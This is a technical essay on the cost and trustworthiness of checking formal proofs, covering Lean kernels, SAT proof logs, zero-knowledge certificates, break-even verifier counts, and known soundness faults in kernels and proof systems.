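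Elaboration can become slow even when a proof contains no difficult idea. The talk from Lean's developers gives an example by Andres Erbsen, a specialist in software verification at Google. A small program reads a number b, sets a to b, and then repeats two commands n times:

```
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

Each round doubles a and subtracts b, so a equals b again at the end of every round. The theorem is that, when the program stops, a equals the number the program read and the program has not changed the memory. A person sees this at once, but the Lean proof goes through the program command by command. With Lean's default framework for tactics, the time this takes grows faster than linearly in n.

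This can happen when each step processes the whole remaining program again. A program with 1,000 commands then takes about 100 times as long to process as one with 100. Also, if a tactic substitutes without simplifying, each round puts two copies of the old expression for `a` into the new one, so the expression grows exponentially unless Lean stores repeated parts only once.

Lean's developers have built a framework, SymM, that preserves this sharing and reuses earlier results. With it, the time for Erbsen's example grows in proportion to n up to at least n = 1,000. They also compared Velvet, a program verifier written in Lean, with Dafny, an established verifier that doesn't use a proof kernel. Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny before it moved to SymM. In preliminary results, Velvet is now faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. The developers say that without such a framework,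 verifying software as large as the Signal messaging system would be "too slow and painful".

For proofs of this kind, elaboration limits checking more than the kernel does. A verifier who receives only the source code has to elaborate the proof again, which can take much longer than the kernel's check, while one who receives an exported proof can skip this step. OpenAI's instructions for building its Navier–Stokes proof reduce this work by having the verifier first download Mathlib in compiled form, so that Lean elaborates only the new files.

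### Short proofs with long calculations

Some proofs move the work from the elaborator to the kernel. Suppose a user writes a function `check` that tries dividing n by every integer from 2 to √n, and proves once that if `check n` returns true, then n is prime. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, the user cites this theorem together with `rfl`, and the kernel confirms the result by evaluating `check 1000003`, which takes 999 divisions. For a prime just above 10¹², the proof is only six characters longer, but the kernel does about a million divisions.

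In this case, checking a proof can take longer than finding it, because a user can run `check` as compiled code while the kernel evaluates it step by step. Some authors therefore accept the compiler into the trusted base, which adds an axiom.

The Arena has a group of small files that can take checkers a surprisingly long time to process. Four of them show how much the reasons can vary.

| Test | File size | Official kernel | Its memory use | nano-lean |
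|---|---|---|---|---|
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 7.8 GB | 0.43 s |
| grind-field-kernel-cancel | 2.3 MB | 25.8 s | 0.4 GB | 2.2 s |
| proj-applied-struct | 0.11 MB | 14.0 s | 1.4 GB | 0.0012 s |
| gf3-matrix-product | 0.78 MB | 1.82 s | 3.5 GB | 0.83 s |

The official kernel takes about a third of a second per megabyte for Mathlib and 30 seconds per megabyte for the first file. Checking that file also takes nearly as much memory as checking all of Mathlib, which is almost 5,000 times as large. File size is therefore a poor guide to the time and memory needed to check a single proof.

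On the file proj-applied-struct, nano-lean is more than 11,000 times faster than the official kernel, so nearly all the official kernel's work there was avoidable. When a kernel compares two expressions, it must choose which definition to unfold first, and a bad choice can lead to a long calculation that a better one would avoid. No checker chooses well every time. For example, nano-lean takes 2.6 seconds on another file, unfold-before-literal, which kefir checks in about 3 milliseconds.

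The matrix test, judging by its name, multiplies matrices over the field with three elements. Nano-lean is only about twice as fast as the official kernel on this test, and several checkers that are much faster than the official kernel on Mathlib are slower than it here. This is probably because a checker has to do the multiplications anyway, so better choices about what to unfold save little work.

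The size of a proof doesn't put an upper limit on the time needed to check it. The Arena includes two files of 24 and 32 kilobytes on which the official kernel ran out of time, though nano-lean accepted both. They are corner cases, and the Arena doesn't specify whether a kernel should accept them. A verifier who receives proofs from strangers therefore needs a time limit, which may mean rejecting some valid proofs.

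### Proofs that record a search

Proofs from SAT solvers take the longest to check. If a formula has a solution, the proof is short, because a checker only has to substitute the values. If it has none, the proof has to rule out every combination of values and can become extremely long.

A modern solver guesses the values of some variables and derives the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and records a new clause that forbids that combination. It then goes back and tries other values. The proof is a log of this search, made up of the clauses recorded on the way to the empty clause.

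A small example shows how a checker verifies one entry in such a log. Take the clauses

1. x or y
2. not x or z
3. not y or z

and suppose the solver adds the clause "z". The checker assumes that z is false. Clause 2 then forces x to be false, clause 3 forces y to be false, and clause 1 has no true alternative left. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the new clause is justified.

The checker quickly finds the right clauses to use when there are only three, but searching through millions can take a long time. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe how proof formats have changed to avoid this search. In earlier formats, such as RUP (reverse unit propagation), solvers wrote down only the new clauses, which made proofs easy to produce but left the checker to search for the clauses that justified each one. In newer formats, each new clause comes with the numbers of the clauses that justify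 it, here 2, 3 and 1. The checker follows these hints without searching, so for ordinary steps its running time is proportional to their length.

The most recent of the formats they describe, LRAT, combines such hints with a more general rule that also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one after they are added. Its designers used the proof assistant ACL2 to prove an LRAT checker correct. LRAT made checking faster than solving, at least with the solver CaDiCaL. Other tools first shorten the proof by removing clauses that aren't needed to reach the final contradiction.

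These improvements make each log entry faster to check, and trimming shortens the log. The trimmed log still grows with the part of the search needed to exclude every solution, and for hard problems it can be far larger than any library of mathematics.

A well-known case is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They proved the first part by giving a colouring. For the second, they ran a SAT solver on 800 processor cores for about two days, which produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, about 34,000 times the size of the Mathlib export.

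The published compressed version is 68 gigabytes, and others can reconstruct the full proof from it. The smaller file is easier to store and send, but a verifier who uses it has to reconstruct the proof as well as check it.

A year later, Heule solved a similar problem by showing that Schur number five is 160. This is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the earlier proof, and Heule had it certified by a formally verified checker. Proofs of this size can therefore be checked in full, but only with a very large computer, so few readers can repeat the check.

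### Certificates for neural networks

Proofs about neural networks involve both kinds of overhead. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is "off" and outputs zero. Knowing which units are on reduces the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to reason about.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes p, which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. A second unit computes q, which is −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The output is y = 2p + 3q. To prove that y is never more than 3, we can consider two cases.

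- If x ≥ 0, the first unit is on and the second off, so y = 2x. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2.
- If x < 0, the second unit is on and the first off, so y = −3x. Multiplying −x ≤ 1 by 3 gives y ≤ 3.

The certificate lists the two cases and the multipliers 2 and 3. In a larger network, each case has many inequalities, and the prover has to solve an optimization problem to find multipliers that combine them into the desired bound. The checker only multiplies and adds. Within each case, the certificate leaves out the prover's search, and checking the multipliers takes much less work than finding them.

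The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 40 units that could each be on or off has up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. Practical verifiers avoid most of them, for instance by proving a bound that holds for many cases at once. The certificate must include every remaining case, because a missing one could contain an input that breaks the rule. A certificate for a network with many difficult cases therefore grows as a SAT proof does.

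If the claim about the network is false, one input is enough to show it. In the example, x = −1 gives y = 3, which refutes the claim that y is never more than 2. Checking such an input takes one run of the network, however long it took to find.

### How much of the search the proof contains

Whether a proof is quick to check depends on how much of the search behind it has to appear in the proof. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding the smaller factor by trial division means trying more than ten million primes, and all but the last fail. The proof is the one multiplication, so it doesn't need to include any of the failed attempts.

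The same search on 2⁶¹ − 1 never finds a factor, because the number is prime. In the first case, the proof needed only the factor that the search found. Here, a proof by trial division must include every failed division, since any of the divisors tried could have been a factor. That takes more than 70 million divisions, and the check repeats all of them.

The AI proofs described above belong with the first number. An agent working on Navier–Stokes could try an approach for hours and abandon it, and the kernel never had to process that work. By the rough estimate above, the ratio of search effort to checking effort was in the billions. For Aleph, comparing hours with seconds gives a ratio of more than 20,000, without counting parallel work. SAT proofs of impossibility and large kernel calculations belong with the second number. Their ratio is close to 1, or below 1 when the kernel is slower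 than the program that found the answer.

How much work a proof takes to check depends on the method of proof as well as the theorem. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which applies to numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, shows that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime with 59 squarings. A verifier checks the theorem behind the test once and can then use it for every number of this form. Similarly, the general Lean proof of the pigeonhole principle replaces a series of ever longer resolution proofs. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for the Pythagorean triples problem, and there may not be one.

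As AI provers improve, they may waste less effort on failed attempts. That would lower the ratio for ordinary proofs too, but probably not to 1. Suppose a model wrote an average Aleph proof correctly at the first attempt, with 15 tokens per line and 100 tokens per second. The 924 lines would take about 140 seconds to write and, by the estimate from Mathlib, one second to check. Checking would take as long as writing only if the model's proofs relied on long calculations or exhaustive searches, where a few lines of source can take a kernel hours to check.

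## When a certificate is worth making: many verifiers, tiny verifiers and secret proofs

Making a certificate takes far more work than running the check it certifies, so a single verifier saves no work by having one made. A large group might save work, because everyone can use the same certificate.

### The break-even number of verifiers

Let K be the time of one full check, V the time to verify a certificate and P the time to make it. Let m be the number of verifiers who would otherwise each run a full check. Without a certificate they spend mK in total. With one, the prover spends P and the verifiers spend mV. The certificate reduces the total if P + mV < mK, which means that

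K > V and m > P/(K − V).

The first condition fails for macroLean's certificate that addition is commutative. Lean checks the proof in 2.6 ms, while verifying the certificate takes at least 135 ms, so the certificate saves no time however many verifiers use it.

For Mathlib, K is 63 seconds with nano-lean, the fastest checker. Nobody has published a value of P, so this estimate uses the proving overhead for the addition theorem, where P/K is about 46,000. That makes P 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days of machine time. If V is 0.28 seconds, as for macroLean's compact certificates, the break-even number, P/(K − V), is also about 46,000 verifiers. It almost equals P/K because V is tiny compared with K. A longer proof doesn't lower the break-even number much further, because P and K grow together.

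This estimate is very rough. Work that doesn't depend on a theorem's size distorts the overhead for small theorems, which was only 9,900 for the smallest one that Wang and colleagues tested. They also certified a different checker, nanoda, which takes 16 minutes on Mathlib according to Lean Kernel Arena. If the prover certifies a nanoda run when the verifiers could have used nano-lean, the break-even number rises to about 700,000. The prover might also run out of memory before finishing.

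A second estimate starts from the speed of current zkVMs, which developers state in megahertz, or millions of processor cycles certified per second. Nano-lean's 63 seconds correspond to 378 billion instructions. The table is based on one cycle per instruction and on published speeds for OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom. Those speeds were measured on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. The January speed comes from Sun (2026), *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0*, and the later ones come from Axiom.

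| Basis for the estimate | Speed | Elapsed time for Mathlib | Total machine time | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macroLean's overhead | – | 34 days | 34 days | 46,000 |
| OpenVM 2.0, January 2026, 16 graphics cards | 139 MHz | 45 min | 12 h | 690 |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, 64 graphics cards | 964 MHz | 6.5 min | 7.0 h | 400 |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, 1 graphics card | 19.4 MHz | 5.4 h | 5.4 h | 310 |

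ZKsync reports a similar speed for its own zkVM, 21.8 MHz on one graphics card, though without the recursion that shortens the certificate. All these figures come from the developers.

These figures are probably too favourable for a proof checker. CoreMark needs little memory, but nano-lean uses 5 GB on Mathlib, and a 32-bit processor like the one in Axiom's test can address only 4.3 GB. A 32-bit processor also needs several instructions for one 64-bit operation. In the table, an hour on a graphics card counts the same as an hour on an ordinary processor. If the card costs ten times as much to run, the last row becomes 3,100.

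But zkVMs are improving quickly. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) presents a preview of OpenVM 2.1 that supports a 64-bit processor. On the same 7,200 Ethereum blocks, with 16 GPUs, it averages 2.4 seconds per block, while the 2.0 Beta took 4.7. Sun warns against using the preview in production, but an equal gain for a Lean checker would lower the break-even number of verifiers to about 160. For Mathlib today, a few hundred to a few thousand verifiers seems a reasonable guess.

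### Who the many verifiers would be

The number m includes only people who would otherwise run a full check. Most Lean users never check Mathlib themselves, so a certificate would save them no computation, though it would give them assurance they now lack. Mathlib also changes daily, and each certificate covers only one version.

A famous theorem might attract enough verifiers to make a certificate worthwhile. Nano-lean checks the Navier–Stokes file in about 16 seconds, and one graphics card could certify that run in an hour and a half at 19.4 MHz. If 10,000 people wanted to check the proof, the certificate would save about 44 hours of computer time in total, or 16 seconds per person.

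The saving is larger if verifiers count download time. For Mathlib, the eight-minute download at 100 megabits per second raises K from one minute to nine and lowers the break-even number from 310 to about 36. Compressing the file would reduce this advantage.

Ethereum has many more verifiers for each computation, since thousands of computers re-execute every block of transactions to confirm the result. A new block arrives every 12 seconds. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* predicts that these computers will instead verify a succinct argument for each block, and Sun describes the same plan in a draft roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation. OpenVM 2.1 takes an average of 5.0 seconds on four graphics cards to produce one, or 20 seconds of machine time per block. If re-executing a block took 0.2 seconds and verifying its succinct argument took 0.05 seconds, the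 break-even number of verifiers would be 133, far below the number of computers involved.

Besides saving work, certificates would let computers check blocks they are too slow to re-execute. The roadmap aims for a billion units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation) per second, about 200 times the present rate. Many of the computers that now re-execute blocks could not keep up with that.

### Verifiers with a hard limit

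If a verifier can't run the full check, the total work no longer matters, and a prover may reasonably spend hours on a certificate for that verifier alone.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, is a good example. Lean Kernel Arena includes evmlean, a Lean checker written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum's contracts. It accepts 106 of the 150 valid test proofs and gives no verdict on the other 44, which include Mathlib and even init-prelude, a 3.6 MB file with some of Lean's most basic definitions. Nano-lean checks that file in 25 ms, using about 150 million instructions. An Ethereum block is limited to 60 million units of gas and one addition uses 3, so a block has room for at most 20 million additions. Even if each of nano-lean's instructions used no more gas than an addition, the check would fill more than seven blocks.

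Verifying a PlonK certificate, the kind that macroLean outputs, uses roughly 300,000 units of gas, or half a percent of a block. Contracts already verify such certificates routinely for payments and other program runs. Services such as ZKsync run transactions outside Ethereum and submit certificates of the results to a contract, which would need too much gas to repeat the transactions itself. Pi Squared's Metamath certificates would let contracts check formal proofs in the same way.

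Program loaders have limits too, because users expect a program to start quickly. Linux lets users run small programs, called eBPF programs, inside the core of the operating system. Its loader examines the paths each program could take, and rejects the program if this requires looking at more than a million instructions. *Ix* proposes that loaders verify certificates instead. It says that the hardware protection that keeps programs apart adds 25 to 33% to processor use, and that software certified as safe might not need it. It projects a verification time of under 100 ms, which would be acceptable when someone opens an application but too slow for a short command that a script runs thousands of times, unless the loader stored earlier results.

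Loaders can sometimes avoid the problem without cryptography. Java compilers add type information to each program so that the loader can verify it in one pass, a method first developed for mobile phones. The hints in LRAT proofs similarly make SAT solvers' results easier to check. If the prover can write a proof that the small device can check quickly enough, a certificate is unnecessary.

An embedded device, such as the controller in a car's brakes, may have less than a megabyte of memory. A 4-kilobyte certificate fits easily, while the most memory-efficient checker that accepts Mathlib uses 2.5 gigabytes. A proof about brake software would not need all of Mathlib, but the checker must still load the definitions and theorems the proof depends on. The device's slow processor would take longer to verify the certificate than the computers used in published tests.

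Few people can store the largest SAT proofs, such as the 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof. A short certificate would let anyone confirm that the check succeeded. However, at the lowest overhead in the table, certifying a check that takes one processor-year would require about 300 years of graphics-card time.

### Cheaper ways to share one check

Verifiers can also rely on somebody else's check without a succinct certificate. This takes much less work, but they have to trust a person, a company or a device.

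The simplest option is a signed result. A trusted organization runs the checker once and signs a message stating that this checker accepted a proof of this statement. Verifying a signature takes well under a millisecond, so with two or more verifiers the total work is less than if each ran the checker. The verifier assumes that the organization is honest and competent, and that nobody has stolen its signing key. Requiring signatures from several organizations makes the verifier less dependent on any one of them. Ten organizations could each check Mathlib with nano-lean in a combined ten and a half minutes, while making a certificate would take hours. If they used ten different checkers, they might also notice a fault in one of them, which a certificate for a single checker would not reveal. Signing a false result is also risky for the signer, because anyone with the proof can repeat the check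 and show that the result is wrong.

Most Lean users download cached builds of the library from a server instead of compiling it themselves. They trust that the server compiled the files correctly and that nobody has altered them since. Ix's developers say certificates could replace this trust, but for now they distribute their own software through a conventional cache.

Users of a cache could make it safer by sampling. One user who checks a random 1% of the library will probably miss a single bad file. But if 1,000 users each independently check a random 1%, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Checking 1% takes each user about 20 seconds with Lean's official kernel. This only works if whoever finds the bad file tells the others, and if everyone receives the same files, because a dishonest server could otherwise send the bad file to just one user.

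With attested hardware, the verifier trusts a chip instead of an organization. Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor runs the checker there, at close to normal speed, and signs the result and a hash of the program with a key the manufacturer built in. The verifier assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody can extract the key. The second assumption failed in 2018, when researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from SGX, Intel's version of this hardware.

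Refereed delegation requires less trust, since the verifier only has to assume that at least one of two checkers is honest, without knowing which. Both checkers run the same program on the same proof. If their results match, the verifier accepts the result. Otherwise, it finds the first step where they disagree and carries out that step itself.

Suppose the run has 16 steps. Both checkers start from the same state, but their final states differ. The verifier asks each for a hash of the computer's memory and registers after step 8. The hashes match, so the dispute must be about a later step. The hashes differ after step 12, match after step 10 and differ after step 11. So the checkers agree on the state before step 11 but not on the state after it. The verifier asks for the few values that step 11 uses, confirms with hash-tree paths that they belong to the agreed state, and performs the step.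 Whichever checker reported a different outcome is wrong.

Each question halves the disputed range, so a run of 378 billion steps takes 39 questions. The checkers only have to hash some of the intermediate states and repeat parts of the run when the verifier asks, without encoding the run as polynomials. For a Lean library, they could first narrow the dispute to one theorem and then, if the verifier can't check that theorem itself, to one instruction.

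Arbitrum, another service that runs transactions outside Ethereum, settles disputes in this way. Its contract accepts a result if nobody challenges it within about a week. The method's main disadvantages are that the verifier has to wait for possible objections and that an honest challenger must be watching and able to respond. A succinct certificate is final as soon as the verifier accepts it, and it needs no challenger. For a contract that has to act at once on a message from a stranger, this can justify the extra work of producing one.

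### When the proof must stay secret

Secrecy is a separate benefit of certificates. It can justify making one for a single verifier, even if V is larger than K, because a verifier who isn't allowed to see the proof can't run a kernel on it.

Laufer and colleagues had proprietary software in mind, and Wang and colleagues also suggest using certificates to disclose security flaws. A researcher who finds a way to break into a program could prove that the attack exists without publishing it, which would put pressure on the manufacturer without helping criminals. In March 2026, Google similarly used a zero-knowledge certificate to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a widely used kind of encryption without revealing the algorithm.

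A signed result can also keep a proof secret from everyone except the signer, and companies already show auditors confidential material this way. Attested hardware can hide the proof even from the owner of the computer that checks it. A zero-knowledge certificate is useful when the two sides can't agree on an auditor or a chip, or when the proof's owner can't risk showing it to anyone.

zkPi hides the proof of a public theorem, but sometimes the system that the theorem describes is secret as well. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a company that must show a regulator or customer that a design meets a public requirement without disclosing the design. Model checking treats a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and establishes that every possible run meets the requirement. The prover commits cryptographically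 to the system's secret starting states and steps, so it can't switch to a different system later.

One of their examples is a program that opens a network connection by sending a message and waiting for a reply. If none arrives, it tries again with a longer possible delay, and gives up after three attempts. The program must never wait forever.

The proof uses a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state. While the program is waiting, the number is

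513 − 256d + t,

where d is the number of failed attempts and t is the remaining delay. With each unit of time, t falls by 1 and so does the number. When the first attempt fails, the number is 513. The second attempt starts with a delay of at most 127, which gives at most 513 − 256 + 127 = 384. It fails at 257, and the third attempt starts at 256 or less. A whole number that keeps falling and never drops below zero must stop, so the waiting must end.

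The ranking function is public, so both sides can list every step that would break its rules, such as one from t = 5 to t = 6 during the same attempt. The prover must then show that the secret system contains none of these forbidden steps. It encodes the system as a polynomial that equals 1 at each step the system can take and 0 at every other, commits to the polynomial, and proves that it is zero at all the forbidden steps. This proof is short, and its length doesn't depend on the number of states. The prover's work grows with the square of the number of states, because a step could connect any two of them.

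For larger systems, Berrang and colleagues describe the steps with inequalities instead of listing them. Suppose a secret rule says that the new delay t′ is at most t − 1. A step that broke the ranking function would have t ≤ t′. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the rule allows no such step. In general, the prover finds multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, and shows in zero knowledge that it knows them.

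A system can require thousands of these contradictions. To avoid proving each one separately, the prover adds them together, weighting each by a power of a random number r. This produces mixed terms that combine data from two different cases, and the prover can choose their values. With the weights 1, r and r², the mixed term for the first and third cases and the genuine term for the second both contain r², so a dishonest prover could use the mixed term to hide an error in the genuine one. The weights 1, r and r³ avoid this because no mixed term has the same power of r as a genuine one. Berrang and colleagues therefore choose exponents so that no three are evenly spaced.

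They tested both methods on a machine with 32 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. DHCP, in the table, is the protocol a device uses to get a network address.

| System | States | Listing steps: prover / verifier | Inequalities: prover / verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | 390 | 2 s / 0.16 s | 1 min / 10 s |
| DHCP, short delays | 3,600 | 1 min / 38 s | 25 min / 3 min |
| DHCP, long delays | 2 million | not run | 25 min / 3 min |
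| Scheduler for four processes | 315 | 0.73 s / 0.33 s | 68 min / 8 min |

The times for the first method leave out the listing, which took 31 minutes for the smaller DHCP system. The verifier has to make the list too, to check that no forbidden step is missing, and this raises its time from 38 seconds to more than half an hour. With inequalities, the time depends on the number of cases, not the number of states. The scheduler has only 315 states but 13,746 cases, and with five processes the prover ran out of memory.

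The benefit of these certificates is secrecy, and verifying them takes longer than checking an ordinary proof would. Finding all the multipliers for both DHCP systems took 43 seconds, and a verifier who could see the systems would only have to check the multipliers. Verifying the zero-knowledge version took three minutes.

How much stays secret depends on the public parts. Anyone who reads the ranking function above can tell that the program makes three attempts and can guess how its delays grow. Berrang and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, the requirement and the ranking function could determine the whole system. They leave open how to choose these public parts so that they reveal less.

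## What the verifier must trust

A verifier who accepts a certificate doesn't have to run the checker or see the proof, but must trust more software and more mathematics than someone who runs a kernel. The table compares the two trusted bases. In both cases, the verifier takes the statement as given.

| What has to hold | Full check | Certificate of a checker run |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Lean's rules don't allow a proof of a contradiction | The same |
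| Checker | Its code follows those rules | The same |
| Compiler | It translates the checker correctly | The same |
| Hardware | The verifier's computer works correctly for the whole check | The verifier's computer works correctly while it verifies the certificate |
| Constraints | – | The equations allow only what the processor allows |
| Proof system | – | False claims fail the tests, even when the prover computes the questions itself |
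| Cryptography | – | Nobody can, for example, find two inputs with the same hash |
| Verifier program | – | It carries out every test that the theory requires |

In zkPi, where a circuit checks the inferences directly, the circuit takes the place of the checker and its compiler.

The certificate reduces only the hardware requirement. If the prover's memory fails during the run, or the prover uses an altered checker, the certificate is invalid. People who would otherwise take somebody's word for the check therefore no longer depend on that person's honesty or equipment, but they must instead trust the assumptions in the last four rows.

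In some systems with very short certificates, including PlonK, the verifier must also trust that the secret random numbers used to generate the system's keys were deleted. Anyone who kept them could certify false claims. Usually many people contribute to the secret, and only one of them needs to be honest.

### Tiny error probabilities and ordinary mistakes

The random tests contribute almost nothing to the risk. For example, a circuit like zkPi's must check that every value it reads from memory matches the memory's contents. For N reads from a memory of k entries, each made of ℓ numbers, Laufer and colleagues give an error probability of at most (1 + ℓ)(N + k)/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. With seven numbers per entry and 134 million reads and entries in total, the numerator is about 2³⁰. In a field with 2²⁵⁴ elements, a common size, the bound is about 2⁻²²⁴, or 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸.

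This bound assumes that the circuit contains the right equations. Consider again the equations for 32-bit addition,

c + 2³²·k = a + b and k(k − 1) = 0,

and suppose that a developer forgets the second one. A prover can then claim that 2 + 2 = 5 by choosing k so that 2³²·k = −1, which has a solution in any of the large prime fields that these systems use. The claim passes every test with certainty, because the prover has satisfied every equation that the circuit contains. Making the field larger or repeating the tests wouldn't help.

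Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, a 2026 article about deployed proof systems, describes one in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments. The circuit had lacked a necessary constraint since 2022 when the researcher Taylor Hornby found the fault in May 2026. The fault could have let someone create counterfeit coins, and because the payments are private, nobody can tell from the records whether anyone did.

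Certificates for secret proofs have the same weakness. When someone finds a fault in a kernel, users can run the corrected kernel on every published proof and learn within minutes or hours which ones fail. If the proof is secret, only its owner can do this, and an owner who had exploited the fault would have no reason to do so.

### Faults in kernels

A fault in a kernel can also make a false claim pass every time, and Lean's kernel has had such faults. According to Carneiro, nobody reported one in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's developers extended that kernel, mainly for speed, with built-in arithmetic on large numbers, direct access to the fields of a structure, and data types that can refer to themselves inside other data types. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

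The changes also affected the logic. Carneiro had earlier proved that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals" (a standard strengthening) is consistent, but that proof doesn't directly cover the new features. He also found an error in one of its technical lemmas, so it is again a conjecture that every expression has essentially only one type. The consistency result still holds because he can prove it without that lemma.

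Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 proof checkers on valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. The official kernel rejects all 97, and it is one of eleven checkers that give the right verdict on every test with an agreed answer. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 21.0 min |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 8.37 min |
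| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | – |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | – |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | – |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 96.3 s |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | – |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | – |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | – |

A dash means the checker did not accept Mathlib. Some of these programs are clearly unfinished, such as canonical-min, which gives no verdict on 59 of the invalid proofs. But rpylean is one of the fastest checkers and handles all of Mathlib, so a checker can work well on valid proofs and still accept an invalid one. The tests also cover only mistakes that someone has already thought of, so a perfect score doesn't rule out others.

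The main reason to run several kernels is that a false proof accepted by one may be rejected by another. If three kernels each have a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. In practice the faults are partly related. For example, six of the nine checkers, apparently from four separate projects, accept the same invalid proof. Judging by the test's name, it involves the self-referring data types that Lean 4 introduced, so different programmers probably made mistakes in the same difficult part of the logic. Even so, a forger needs one proof that gets past every kernel, and the verifier can choose the kernels after receiving it.

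When kernels disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. Lean4Lean accepts none of the invalid proofs but rejects seven valid ones, including the Navier–Stokes file. The official kernel and 26 other checkers accept that file, and the remaining eight return no verdict. Lean4Lean's rejection is weak evidence against the theorem, because a checker can reject a valid proof.

### Checkers with correctness proofs

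A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean partly for this purpose, since Lean can express theorems about Lean programs. By 2024 he had formalized the typing rules and proved some of their basic properties. The checker's correctness still depended on several conjectures, including the one about unique types.

Other projects have since gone further. *Ix* reports a theorem about its checker, which handles Ix's own format and is derived from con-leche, another verified checker. By this theorem, any collection of definitions and theorems that the checker accepts has a model in set theory and contains no proof of a contradiction. In the Arena, con-leche accepts Mathlib in 17 minutes and gives no wrong verdicts, though it declines to judge nine tests.

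By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Any such theorem about a checker must therefore either assume something Lean can't prove or concern a checker that rejects some proofs that Lean's rules allow. Lean's kernel also has to check the theorem, but this is less circular than it sounds. To defeat both checks, an accidental fault in the kernel would have to let through a false theorem about the other checker, and that checker would have to accept the same invalid proofs.

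The Ix theorem doesn't cover IxVM, the version of the checker written for the proving system, so a certificate from Ix would show that this unverified version accepted the proof.

### A false certificate that passed

A certificate carries over every fault in the program it certifies. An example is Google's certificate of March 2026 for a faster quantum attack on encryption. Google kept secret the quantum circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve, the central step of the attack. The company wrote a simulator that runs the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the results, and counts the quantum bits and operations. It then used the zkVM SP1 to certify a run of the simulator on the secret circuit.

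This is a very strong statistical test. A circuit that gave wrong results for 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced its own certificate for a seemingly better circuit, and Google's verifier accepted it (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). The company claimed 8.3 million operations, compared with Google's 17 million, and 1,164 quantum bits, compared with Google's best of 1,175. It also claimed that the circuit used no Toffoli gates, which are hard to carry out on quantum hardware. The circuit actually used almost 6 million of them, and no quantum computer could run it.

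SP1 and the cryptography had worked correctly. The faults were in Google's simulator, which left out a safety check on its input and failed to enforce one of the rules quantum circuits must obey. Google has corrected both, and its scientific claims stand. Trail of Bits could find the faults because Google had published the simulator. The false certificate had the same verifying key as the genuine ones and looked just like them, so nobody could have found the faults by examining it.

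Like Google's simulator, a Lean checker in a zkVM reads a file from a prover who may be dishonest. macroLean's checker, nanoda, accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs in the Arena, but if someone later finds a fault in it, all the certificates for the faulty version become doubtful. Users could ask for certificates from several checkers, which would take little extra time to verify, but the prover would have to do the work again for each one.

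Long proving times can also lead developers to make the checker itself less safe. Trail of Bits thinks Google left out the safety check to shorten the certified run. With macroLean's 46,000-fold overhead for the addition theorem, a check that adds one second to an ordinary run would add almost 13 hours to the proving time. Developers of ordinary kernels have much less to gain by removing such checks.

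### Faults in the proof systems

Other faults are in the proof systems themselves, and even a perfect checker does not protect against them. Many involve the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which uses a hash to produce the verifier's questions. The hash must cover every value that the prover can choose and that affects the verifier's tests, including the claim itself. If it omits a value, the prover can learn the questions first and then choose that value.

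OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six systems: Jolt and Nexus, which Pi Squared had tested, and Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The faults could have let a prover certify a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Four of the teams responded within a week, and all six have since fixed the fault, usually by changing one or two lines of code.

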